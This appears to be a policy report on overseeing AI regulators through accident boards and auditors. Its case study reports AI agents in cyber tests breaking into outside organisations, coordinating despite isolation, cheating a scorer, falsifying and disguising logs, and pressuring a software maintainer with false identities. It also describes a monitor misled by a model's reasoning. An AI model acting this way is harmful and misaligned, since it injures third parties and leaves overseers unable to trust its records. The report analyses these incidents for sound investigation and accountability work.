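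A one-year ban on evaluators joining developers whose models they recently tested seems reasonable. Banning them from the whole industry would be much harder on them, because few other employers need their skills, and the government should pay anyone it keeps out of work. Recruits from developers also need rules, because federal officials generally cannot work on matters that affect their own investments, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. With only six developers, an evaluator excluded from cases involving a former employer and its closest rivals could have little to do. Congress could let recruits transfer such shares to a trustee with orders to sell them as soon as possible, and bar the recruits from working on their former employer's models until the sale.

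### Signs of underfunding

A shortage of money usually affects work without deadlines first. Before 2002, the FDA could not spend its drug-review fees on monitoring medicines after approval, and that monitoring did not keep pace with faster reviews. An AI body with the same problem would test every new release but never retest models after updates or develop harder tests. Other warning signs are test reports that arrive after a model's release, growing reliance on companies' own results, and rules still unwritten after their legal deadline.

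CAISI shows some of these signs, such as assessments that appear after release. But officials ordered the pause in its public reports, so more money would not have prevented it. The EU AI Office has posts it can't fill, and a larger budget would do little to help with that. A body could make the cause of such problems easier to identify by publishing each year how many releases it tested before launch, how many weeks it had for each, how much of its budget it left unspent and how long its vacancies lasted.

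## Investigating AI accidents

After a serious accident, somebody has to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. In transport, many countries give this job to accident boards that are separate from the regulator, because the regulator's own rules may be among the causes. When AI models under test broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026, no such board existed for AI, and the organisations that ran the tests did most of the investigation.

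### Why aviation separates the two jobs

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the helicopter route, its controllers were directing both aircraft, and it held records of earlier near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident board, counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner came close to each other near the airport. If the FAA had led the inquiry, it would have had to report that it had overlooked its own data.

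Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that when one body plays several roles, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

### How the NTSB investigates

An airline must immediately notify the NTSB of an accident, and of certain dangerous events in which nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight. It must preserve the wreckage, recorders and maintenance records. Investigators then go to the site, interview staff and, if necessary, subpoena evidence.

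The NTSB has the airline, the manufacturer and others take part in an investigation as "parties", because their engineers know the aircraft best. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers, help decide the cause, or publish their own version early. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance software after Tesla released details of the crash.

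A preliminary report with the basic facts usually appears after about a month. The final report, with the probable cause and recommendations, takes one to two years, and the board's members vote on it in public. The board can warn people sooner. In the Washington case, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March 2025, held a 33-hour hearing that summer and finished about a year after the accident, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

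Federal law bars people who sue over an accident from using the board's report, including its view of the cause, as evidence. They can still use the investigators' factual records. These rules let companies and crews speak more freely while keeping the facts available to victims' families. Prosecutors and regulators can run their own inquiries.

The recommendations are not binding, but the Transportation Department must answer those addressed to it within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. By the board's own count, recipients have acted satisfactorily on more than 80% of its recommendations. The rate is lower for the most expensive ones. In September 2026 the NTSB judged the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations from the Washington collision "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not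 agreed to require a system that could have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The board had urged similar requirements several times over two decades, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

The board can then take its case to Congress. In February 2026 it told House committees that a bill written in response to the collision left out many of the board's recommendations, and the next month its staff helped the committees revise the bill.

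### How secure small boards are

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which Congress modelled on the NTSB in 1990, investigates explosions and leaks at industrial plants with about a tenth of the NTSB's budget. In 2013, a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The CSB concluded that the main federal programmes for preventing chemical accidents did not cover the substance that exploded, a criticism that the two regulators running those programmes would have found hard to make themselves.

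President Trump's 2026 budget proposed closing the CSB by the end of September 2026. The administration argued that the board duplicated work that regulators could do, and that regulators, unlike the board, could act on what they found. Congress funded the board for 2026 anyway, as it had when the first Trump administration made similar proposals. But a small board can become weak without being abolished. For more than a year and a half from May 2020, only one of the CSB's five seats was filled.

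Companies can also delay a small board's investigations. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its owner, Transocean, disputed the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's authority over offshore rigs and refused to comply fully with its subpoenas. A federal appeals court sided with the board in 2014, and the board published the last volumes of its report in 2016. A law creating an AI board could avoid a similar dispute by stating that the board's authority covers unreleased models.

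In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, although the law allowed dismissal only for reasons it listed, and Brown sued. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, if this protection from dismissal survives at all, it does so mainly for bodies that only gather information. The NTSB is close to being such a body, but it also hears appeals from pilots and mariners whose licences the government has suspended or revoked. An AI board that did not hear appeals of this kind would have a better claim to protection.

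The NTSB still criticised the FAA eight months after Brown's removal. Losing members is a more practical danger, because the board needs three to act. Four members signed the February letter to Congress, and in August the NTSB announced that one of them, Michael Graham, was retiring.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, the nearest thing to an accident board for software, had even less protection. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021. It had no subpoena power, and its members included people from technology companies, but in 2024 it published a severe report on how Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read government email. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking operation. The case shows that a board can investigate a digital failure in public and that an AI board needs to be created by statute.

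### What companies already have to report

California's SB 53 normally gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Stolen model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury, and a third category requires catastrophic harm. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The federal FRONTIER Act would be broader, because three of its four triggers, including loss of control, require no harm.

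In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice that most of them have signed sets reporting deadlines of two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. Companies must also investigate incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act does not specifically require suppliers of finished AI systems to report their findings.

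Reporting an accident to government is only the first step in investigating it. The 1990 law that created the CSB required it to write a rule making companies report accidents. The CSB did so only in 2020, after a court ordered it to, and until then it relied heavily on the news to learn of accidents. AI researchers still rely heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, but volunteers and editors build it mainly from press reports, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes. The Federation of American Scientists considers such collections better suited to public accountability than to government use. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wants a national database so that companies can look for root causes across several incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Such a database would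 help find patterns, but somebody would still have to examine the worst cases in depth. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still in its early stages.

### Proposals for an AI accident board

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed a federal investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. They argue that no agency now has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate AI accidents, and that the only outsiders to examine OpenAI's accident did so with the company's consent. The investigator could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts. To protect companies, investigations would begin only when clear triggers were met and would be limited to the incident, and one agency would take priority over others, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026).

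*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further, proposing an agency that could demand whatever it needed to find the root cause and require companies to adopt the security changes it recommended. Dangerous faults might then last for weeks instead of decades. But if one of those changes later failed, the agency would have to investigate its own order. It would avoid this conflict if it only made recommendations, each with a short deadline for a public answer, and left the orders to the regulator.

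METR proposed in July 2026 that companies let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The investigations would cover what the models did, whether they deceived people or worked together, whether training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's fixes would work (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Companies could start immediately, but they could also refuse.

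The table compares these proposals with the reporting duties.

| Scheme | Trigger | Access to evidence | Confidentiality | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena's federal body | Serious incidents that meet clear triggers | Compelled documents and testimony; examination of systems | Legal protection for some company information | — |
| 2025 incident regime | Incidents threatening national security | Everything needed for root-cause analysis | — | — |
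| METR's proposal | The most serious misbehaviour by agents | Running the models; full transcripts; interviews; searches of training data | — | Weeks or months; basic facts sooner |
| California SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Company's report | Reports exempt from public-records requests | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | Company's report | — | 72 hours |
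| FRONTIER Act | Four triggers, three without harm | Company's report | — | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | Company's report; Commission can demand more | Officials must protect trade secrets | 2 to 15 days |

None of the state or federal reporting rules in the table would produce an independent finding about why an accident happened.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

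OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and investigated it with help from CrowdStrike, a security company, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Their separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report.

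The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators also reported that the agents had tried to cheat the test's automated scorer and falsify their own records.

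OpenAI cooperated with the investigators. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice and gave them many more records when they said the first set was incomplete. It shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and let nine researchers speak with the investigators at some length. METR took no fee, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use.

But OpenAI also set the limits. It chose the dates and agreed the scope, which left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the quality of the company's investigation and repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a broad description of the terms. METR said that no unexplained redaction affected its conclusions. It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again influenced some of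 its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings.

An accident board could have examined what the agents did inside OpenAI's infrastructure without needing an invitation. It could also have asked why the company took a week to notice, and assessed the repairs. The company could have objected to publishing trade secrets, but the board would have decided what to publish. The voluntary arrangement had one clear advantage, speed. The investigators published a detailed report 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. A board would probably have found it hard to match that, though it could hire the same people.

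IAPP (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley also planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by October 1. A committee can demand answers, but it would struggle to analyse thousands of long transcripts itself.

### Anthropic's changing explanation

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

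Anthropic deserves credit for looking, since nobody outside the company had reported a problem. It first explained the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed the systems were part of the exercise.

In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that explanation. It had re-run the models from various points in the original records while changing the evidence they saw. One model, Claude Mythos 5, still took harmful actions when the evidence that the systems were real was made clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models as well as the faulty set-up. It said it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents and should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it had written.

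The first search had also missed an incident from January. Anthropic found the records while gathering material for METR, so the outside review helped before it began. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR's agreement with Anthropic was broader than its agreement with OpenAI. The Anthropic agreement ran for eight weeks, could be extended, covered records outside the dates of the incidents, and let employees share confidential information.

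It is normal to change an explanation as evidence comes in, and accident boards do it too. They usually publish only facts in the first month, which avoids the problem Anthropic had. A company's early explanation is harder to trust because some explanations cost the company much less than others. For example, blaming a faulty connection that is cheap to repair would cost it less than saying that its model, which may be its main product, is reckless.

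### A government tester investigates itself

UK AISI had its own accident the same month. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a cyber test and stopped the test within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) described 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused to accept it. UK AISI found no resulting harm.

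The institute published its account within about a week and admitted its mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, the developers' safeguards were off, and nobody was monitoring the test live. Staff had also set up some tasks wrongly, so the agents had reason to think no permitted solution existed. In October, UK AISI published another study of why the model behaved as it did. It also planned an outside review by METR.

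Even so, the institute was judging its own decisions. Its report describes UK AISI as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", which would be more credible coming from an outsider. The hardest question for a self-review is why the harmful runs took place between July 25 and 28, after OpenAI had announced its accident on July 21 and Anthropic had stopped all its cyber tests on July 23. The institute admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. An independent investigator would also have asked who at the institute knew about OpenAI's accident, and whether anybody had proposed stopping.

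METR would be a good choice for the technical work, but it already works with UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would have to review all three. A British accident board would not have to maintain working relationships with them. It would need to be outside the department responsible for UK AISI, since its findings might embarrass ministers too.

A board would also have looked at the three cases together. In each, the developers' usual safeguards were off, and at least some agents had tasks they could not finish in the intended way. The designers of OpenAI's test estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited as instructed. Some of Anthropic's agents could not reach their assigned targets. Impossible tasks don't explain all the misbehavior, because some agents at UK AISI misbehaved even when they had what they needed. But the impossible tasks justified an urgent warning in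 July to every tester to check that tasks were solvable and internet connections were closed, and nobody had the job of sending one.

### Where the analogy with aircraft fails

Crash investigators can usually find and guard the wreckage, but evidence of an AI accident is mostly on the company's computers, where routine operations can destroy it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) therefore proposes an order for collecting evidence, starting with whatever will disappear first. Most of the transcripts METR used at OpenAI were missing some of the agents' activity, partly because their workspaces had been reset, and the transcripts did not record when each action took place.

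When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, investigators lost the cockpit recording because the recorder kept only the last two hours of audio and nobody saved it in time. Congress responded by requiring recorders that keep 25 hours. A similar record-keeping rule for AI could build on *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used.

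Unlike aircraft, AI agents might also tamper with the records that investigators need. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised, though only in small and obvious tests. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held their messages, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until July 20. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered them in any important way but could not rule it out. Companies should therefore send a copy of their logs to a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

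Another difficulty is the volume of evidence, which led METR to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors and tended to accept the attackers' point of view. METR saw no sign that they lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A board should use a model from a different developer and have people check a random sample of its work.

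A model's written reasoning can also be wrong, so it is more like a witness statement than a flight recording. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems read Mythos 5's reasoning, accepted its claim that the environment was simulated, and missed the incident. Unlike crash investigators, people investigating AI accidents can repeat the accident with one detail changed, but they need the model to do it. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model after the attack, which was a sensible precaution, but a board would need the power to have the model restored under secure conditions.

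Aircraft of one type share a design for decades, so a lesson from one crash can protect thousands of flights. AI companies replace their models within months, so a two-year investigation would describe a model that nobody uses anymore. The investigation's findings about testing would stay useful for longer, because companies share methods and suppliers. One outside partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. An AI board should publish facts within a month and send warnings as soon as it has grounds for them.

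Near misses should get more weight than current reporting laws give them. The summer's incidents killed nobody, so a board that investigated only deaths would have ignored them all, and most would probably not have met California's definition of a reportable incident. But a board could not investigate every odd action, since METR's earlier review of four companies had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. One workable trigger for an investigation would be any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, even if it does no damage. The board could also examine a sample of less serious reports.

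Investigators also need rules for working across borders. Under an international aviation agreement, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. In the British case, a London institute was testing American models, which acted on an American platform. No treaty determines which country would lead an inquiry into such an incident, or requires a developer in one country to preserve evidence for investigators in another.

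## Auditing the regulator

Auditors can examine a regulator before anything goes wrong, while an accident board usually does so only afterward. Auditors read the regulator's files, question its staff and check whether it did what the law requires. American agencies are audited by an inspector general, who works inside the agency, and by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Britain relies mainly on an outside auditor, the National Audit Office (NAO).

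### How inspectors general work

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after finding mismanagement at the health department and weaknesses in the department's own auditors. A Senate committee saw an "inherent conflict of interest" in letting officials who run a programme control the people who audit it. The Act created 12 inspectors general, and by July 2026 there were 70, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026).

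Inspectors general choose their own staff and take confidential complaints from employees. An agency head can't stop an audit, except in some national security cases. If an inspector general reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the agency head must send the report to Congress unaltered within seven days. The inspector general can't order the agency to fix anything, but must publish recommendations within three days of finalizing them and tell Congress twice a year which ones the agency has not carried out.

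Congress has strengthened the Act four times. In 1988 it added inspectors general at smaller agencies and gave those at large agencies separate budget accounts. In 2008 it required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, and in 2016 it improved their access to records. The most recent changes, in 2022, require the notice to include a "substantive rationale" and limit who can fill a vacancy temporarily. The president can still remove an inspector general for any reason.

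### The January 2025 dismissals

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 18 inspectors general, by the Congressional Research Service's count, though press reports usually gave 17. He had not notified Congress, and the inspectors general learned of their dismissal from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Trump told reporters that some people thought some of them were unfair or not doing their jobs.

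Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, including those for defence, health and labour. The broadcaster CJME reported that the Justice Department said the law lets a president remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions", because the notice rule is in a separate sentence from the removal power. Judge Ana Reyes ruled on September 24, 2025 that the president had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them. She wrote that being kept from work for 30 days was not "irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). And if they returned, the president could send the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

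Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the case about removing trade commissioners. After that ruling, the two sides began preparing for a final judgment in July 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The president had nominated replacements for four of the eight posts within about three months of the lawsuit.

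So a president can ignore the notice rule and still get the vacancy he wants, even if a court then rules against him and perhaps awards some back pay. A stricter deadline would not change this, because the rule protects the official for only a month. Congress would do better to protect the official's work, which does not require a judge to reinstate anybody. An AI law could require the office to send GAO and the oversight committees a list of every open audit, with its working papers, on the day an inspector general leaves. It could also require GAO to investigate the removal, an idea that Congress considered and dropped in the 1970s.

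Congress could also try to protect the inspector general from being fired without cause. *Slaughter* left some room for such protection at bodies that only gather information, but many inspectors general can carry guns and make arrests, which looks much more like executive power. An inspector general for an AI regulator could probably do without police powers and refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department.

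A government can also weaken these offices without dismissing anyone. In September 2025, White House budget officials held back money for the council that coordinates inspectors general, and the council effectively closed for more than a month. The shared website for inspectors general's reports went offline, as did several offices' web forms for reporting fraud. The Congressional Research Service also describes persistently high vacancies, political appointees in management posts at some offices, and a sharp fall in the number of reports some offices issued in the first half of fiscal 2026.

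### GAO and the National Audit Office

GAO's head, the comptroller general, is much harder to remove than an inspector general. The table compares the three kinds of auditor, using the rules for an inspector general at a large American department.

| | Inspector general | GAO | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | President, with the Senate's consent | President, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission suggests names | The monarch, after a House of Commons vote on a name that the prime minister and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee support |
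| Term | No limit | 15 years, once | 10 years, once |
| Removal | By the president, with 30 days' notice to Congress | By Congress, through impeachment or a joint resolution for stated reasons | By the monarch, at the request of both Houses of Parliament |
| Documents | Direct access to the agency's records | Legal right to agencies' records; can sue if refused, with exceptions | Legal right to departments' records |
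| Reports to | Agency head and Congress | Congress | House of Commons |
| If officials ignore advice | Lists open recommendations for Congress | Agency must tell Congress within 180 days what it has done | Committee questions senior officials in public; government replies in writing |

*The changing of GAO's guard*, by CREW, a Washington group that campaigns on government ethics, points out that Congress limited the president's role in choosing GAO's head to picking the nominee. Congress recommends candidates, confirms the choice and controls removal. This control helps keep GAO independent of the president, but it also means GAO can't enforce anything, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. GAO can report that an AI regulator approved a dangerous model carelessly, but Congress couldn't give it the power to reverse the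 approval.

The head of the UK's National Audit Office (NAO) is an officer of the House of Commons, and a commission of MPs reviews the NAO's budget, so ministers don't decide how much their auditor can spend. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) competes for money with everything else in Congress's own budget, and a House committee tried to halve its funding in 2025. The British system also makes it harder for a department to quietly ignore a report, because its top civil servant usually has to answer questions about the report in public.

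But British law forbids the NAO from questioning the merits of a policy's objectives. It could report that UK AISI tests too few models before release, or that ministers delayed the institute's findings, but not that ministers were wrong to leave testing voluntary.

### GAO's disputes and its next head

GAO reports that in recent years agencies have carried out roughly 70% to 80% of its recommendations within four years. This is a good record for an office that can't compel agencies to act, though a new form counts as much as a new safety system. GAO also lists the recommendations it considers most urgent, and Congress can learn more from which of these are still open than from the overall rate.

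GAO has clashed with the executive branch since 2025. It decided in several cases that the administration had unlawfully withheld money Congress had provided, including money for electric-car chargers, and the White House budget office rejected its reasoning. GAO also refused to admit a team from the administration's cost-cutting unit, saying that it belongs to Congress. In November 2026, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins dismissed GAO's findings about her plans to relocate staff as a partisan attack.

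The dispute now extends to who will run GAO. Gene Dodaro finished a 15-year term in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, a GAO official for more than three decades, has been acting comptroller general since. A 1980 law requires a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders to recommend at least three candidates. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, went ahead in November 2026 without convening the commission. Members had 24 hours to suggest names, whereas the previous search took more than a year, according to *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026).

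The president chose Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office. GAO has been reviewing that office's decisions to withhold money. Ueland told senators that he was not "a plant" and had hardly discussed the job with the budget director, Russell Vought (Heckman and Newhouse (2026), in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). A committee approved him by December 1. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, has kept him out of a group vote on nominees, so the Senate would have to vote on him separately (Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*).

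The two parties sent separate lists last time, as Paul tells his critics, but the commission had first interviewed about 20 candidates. In 1981, soon after the law took effect, the commission voted to recommend eight candidates, and President Reagan nominated one of them, Charles Bowsher. The commission split in the 1990s, but David Walker was on both parties' lists and President Clinton's. Walker now warns that skipping the process would damage the credibility of whoever gets the job.

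Ueland might turn out to be independent, since a single 15-year term gives him little reason to please anyone. If confirmed this month, he would serve until late 2041, through the next four presidential elections. The long term protects a good auditor, but it would also make a partisan one very hard to remove, so the selection process matters more for GAO than for almost any other body discussed here. A hurried choice would save Congress a few months but could affect GAO's audits of AI regulators for 15 years.

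### Who audits AI work now

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so the Commerce inspector general can audit it. The inspector general could ask why CAISI paused its public reports or who ordered its web page on testing agreements deleted. But CAISI's $10 million is less than 0.1% of the department's budget of more than $10 billion. An inspector general who chose audits by the amount of money at risk would audit weather satellites and the census long before CAISI. Congress could therefore require a review of CAISI every two years.

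Much of the government's AI work falls outside the Commerce inspector general's authority. The National Security Agency, which runs the classified tests, has its own inspector general. So does the Energy Department, where the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put the testing programme it proposes. No inspector general covers the White House. If three senior CAISI officials move there, as the administration planned in October, no inspector general will be able to review the decisions they make. The same is already true of the Super Intelligence Force's decisions.

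GAO could still ask for White House documents, but it has struggled to get them. It sued in 2002 for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Cheney, but a judge dismissed the case. Congress has since confirmed GAO's right to sue, though the president can still withhold some kinds of records. The NAO could still audit UK AISI if the institute joined the prime minister's office, because the NAO audits that part of government too.

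A new AI department wouldn't automatically get an inspector general. Congress would have to add the department to the list in the Inspector General Act, and should do so in the law that creates the department. Otherwise the department could spend its first years, when it will be writing rules and hiring from industry, without an internal auditor. The law should also give the inspector general a separate budget account.

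Either the president or the commissioners could appoint a commission's inspector general. The president appoints the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At many smaller commissions the members do, and two-thirds of them must agree in writing to a removal. On a five-member AI commission, removal would take four votes, which formally gives the inspector general more protection than a presidential appointee has. Since *Slaughter*, however, a president may be able to replace commissioners who vote against the president's wishes.

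### Would a special inspector general suit AI?

Congress has sometimes created a special inspector general for one subject. The Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (SIGTARP) tracked the money that the government used to rescue banks starting in 2008, and the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) tracked American spending in that country. Both offices have closed, and no special inspector general operates today.

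The great advantage of special inspectors general is that they can investigate across departments. SIGAR could examine the whole effort to train Afghan forces, while the Pentagon's inspector general could examine only the Pentagon's share. Government AI testing is also split between agencies. Suppose the National Security Agency learned from a classified test that a model could attack power stations, and CAISI, unaware of this, told the model's developer that it had found nothing serious. Each agency's own inspector general might conclude that the agency had followed its procedures, and only someone who could see both agencies' files would find the failure.

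The model fits AI badly in other ways. The two special inspectors general existed to oversee very large sums, and had to publish quarterly statements of spending and revenue. AI testing costs little, and its worst failures would be bad decisions, which a spending report doesn't show. Congress designs these offices to close, but AI regulation has no obvious end date. New offices can also start badly. Congress created SIGAR in January 2008, and its first head resigned three years later, after other inspectors general reviewed its work and found serious weaknesses.

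Congress already has a cheaper way to cover several departments. For some overseas military operations, the law requires the inspectors general for defence, the State Department and foreign aid to work together, with one as the lead. A similar law for AI could make the Commerce inspector general the lead and require those at Energy and the National Security Agency to share their findings and plan joint audits. All three would need some staff cleared to see all the test results. This arrangement wouldn't cover the White House, so Congress should also require any White House office that directs AI tests to keep its records where GAO can see them.

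### What an auditor should check

An auditor can find out whether the regulator is doing its job without knowing whether a model is safe. Five checks would catch many of the failures described in earlier sections.

- **Missed deadlines.** The auditor compares each date in the law with the date on which the regulator acted. If a rule is late, staff records should show whether the cause was a lack of money, an empty post or an instruction to wait.
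- **Untested releases.** For every model the law covers, the auditor lists when testers got access, when they finished and when the company released it. The list should include major updates, because a regulator could test every new model and never look at it again.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Financial disclosures show who owns shares in a developer. The auditor should also check who took part in a decision about a former employer, and who was discussing a job with a company while testing its model.
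- **Unexplained approvals.** The file for each decision should contain the testers' advice and, if a superior overruled it, the reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the government had approved it. An auditor with the emails could probably settle the question.
- **Treatment of dissenting staff.** The auditor looks for poor appraisals, transfers and departures soon after somebody objected to a decision, and interviews people who have left.

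The last check is the easiest for an agency to defeat because it depends on staff speaking up, and frightened staff say nothing. Inspectors general can also intimidate staff. In 2013 a federal office that protects whistleblowers found that two senior officials working for the Commerce Department's inspector general had threatened staff with bad appraisals unless they promised not to criticise the inspector general's office to Congress or the press. An AI law should therefore let employees take complaints to GAO instead of an inspector general.

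An AI regulator makes few enough decisions for an auditor to read nearly all of them, which is impossible for tax and benefits auditors, who face millions of cases. Suppose the regulator decided on 48 releases a year, as in the earlier costing, and approved five of them without written reasons. An auditor who read 12 files at random would have about a 78% chance of finding at least one of the five, while an auditor who read all 48 would find all five.

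### An audit of government AI risk assessments

GAO has already audited part of the government's work on AI risk. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking, to assess how AI could endanger their sectors. The agencies sent their assessments to the Department of Homeland Security, which had written the guidance for them, and GAO published its review of the assessments in December 2024.

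GAO's auditors compared the assessments, which covered 16 sectors, with six steps that a sound risk assessment needs:

1. Document the method.
2. Identify how the sector uses AI.
3. Identify what could go wrong.
4. Evaluate how serious each risk is.
5. Identify safeguards.
6. Match the safeguards to the risks.

GAO also interviewed officials about why steps were missing. No assessment fully covered all six steps. The most important gap was in evaluating the risks. None of the assessments measured both how much harm an event would do and how likely it was, so agencies couldn't tell which dangers most needed safeguards. GAO traced part of the problem to gaps in the department's guidance, and the department agreed with GAO's recommendation to fix them quickly.

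The audit found a real weakness without testing any AI models. The weakness was at the source of the assessments, so one correction could improve every later one. But GAO checked only whether the agencies had taken the right steps, so an agency that guessed a one-in-a-million probability for a likely disaster would have done better on this audit than one that honestly left the number out.

### Can auditors judge safety decisions?

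The Congressional Research Service cites observers who think that inspectors general pay too much attention to whether a programme followed the rules and too little to whether it worked. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies government, compares this approach to counting the people who attend a job training course without asking how many of them found jobs. An AI regulator audited this way would get credit for 48 punctual test reports even if the tests could not detect a dangerous model. Its staff might then spend their time making files look complete.

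Auditors who second-guess expert evaluators can also do harm, because the evaluators may choose tests that are easy to defend, as they would under the threat of lawsuits.

A case from the nuclear industry suggests that an auditor can say something useful about a technical decision. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant early so that its reactor lid could be inspected. The owner objected, and the commission let the plant run until February 2002. Weeks after it shut down, workers found that acid had eaten a hole in the lid. The commission's inspector general investigated and reported that the commission had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger, when the rules required the plant to provide reasonable assurance of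 safety.

The commission's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the finding and said that engineers had weighed the risk properly with the evidence they had. The inspector general had asked what standard the law set, what standard the staff applied and why they changed their minds. An investigator can answer those questions from documents and interviews, without knowing more about steel than the engineers do. The same approach would work for an AI regulator that drafted an order against a model and then withdrew it. Its weakness at Davis-Besse was that the inspector general reported late, in December 2002, about ten months after the plant had shut down.

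Auditors can also test an agency's results directly, which can reveal failures that even perfect training records would not. In 2015, undercover staff from the Homeland Security inspector general's office got fake weapons and explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to press accounts of the classified findings.

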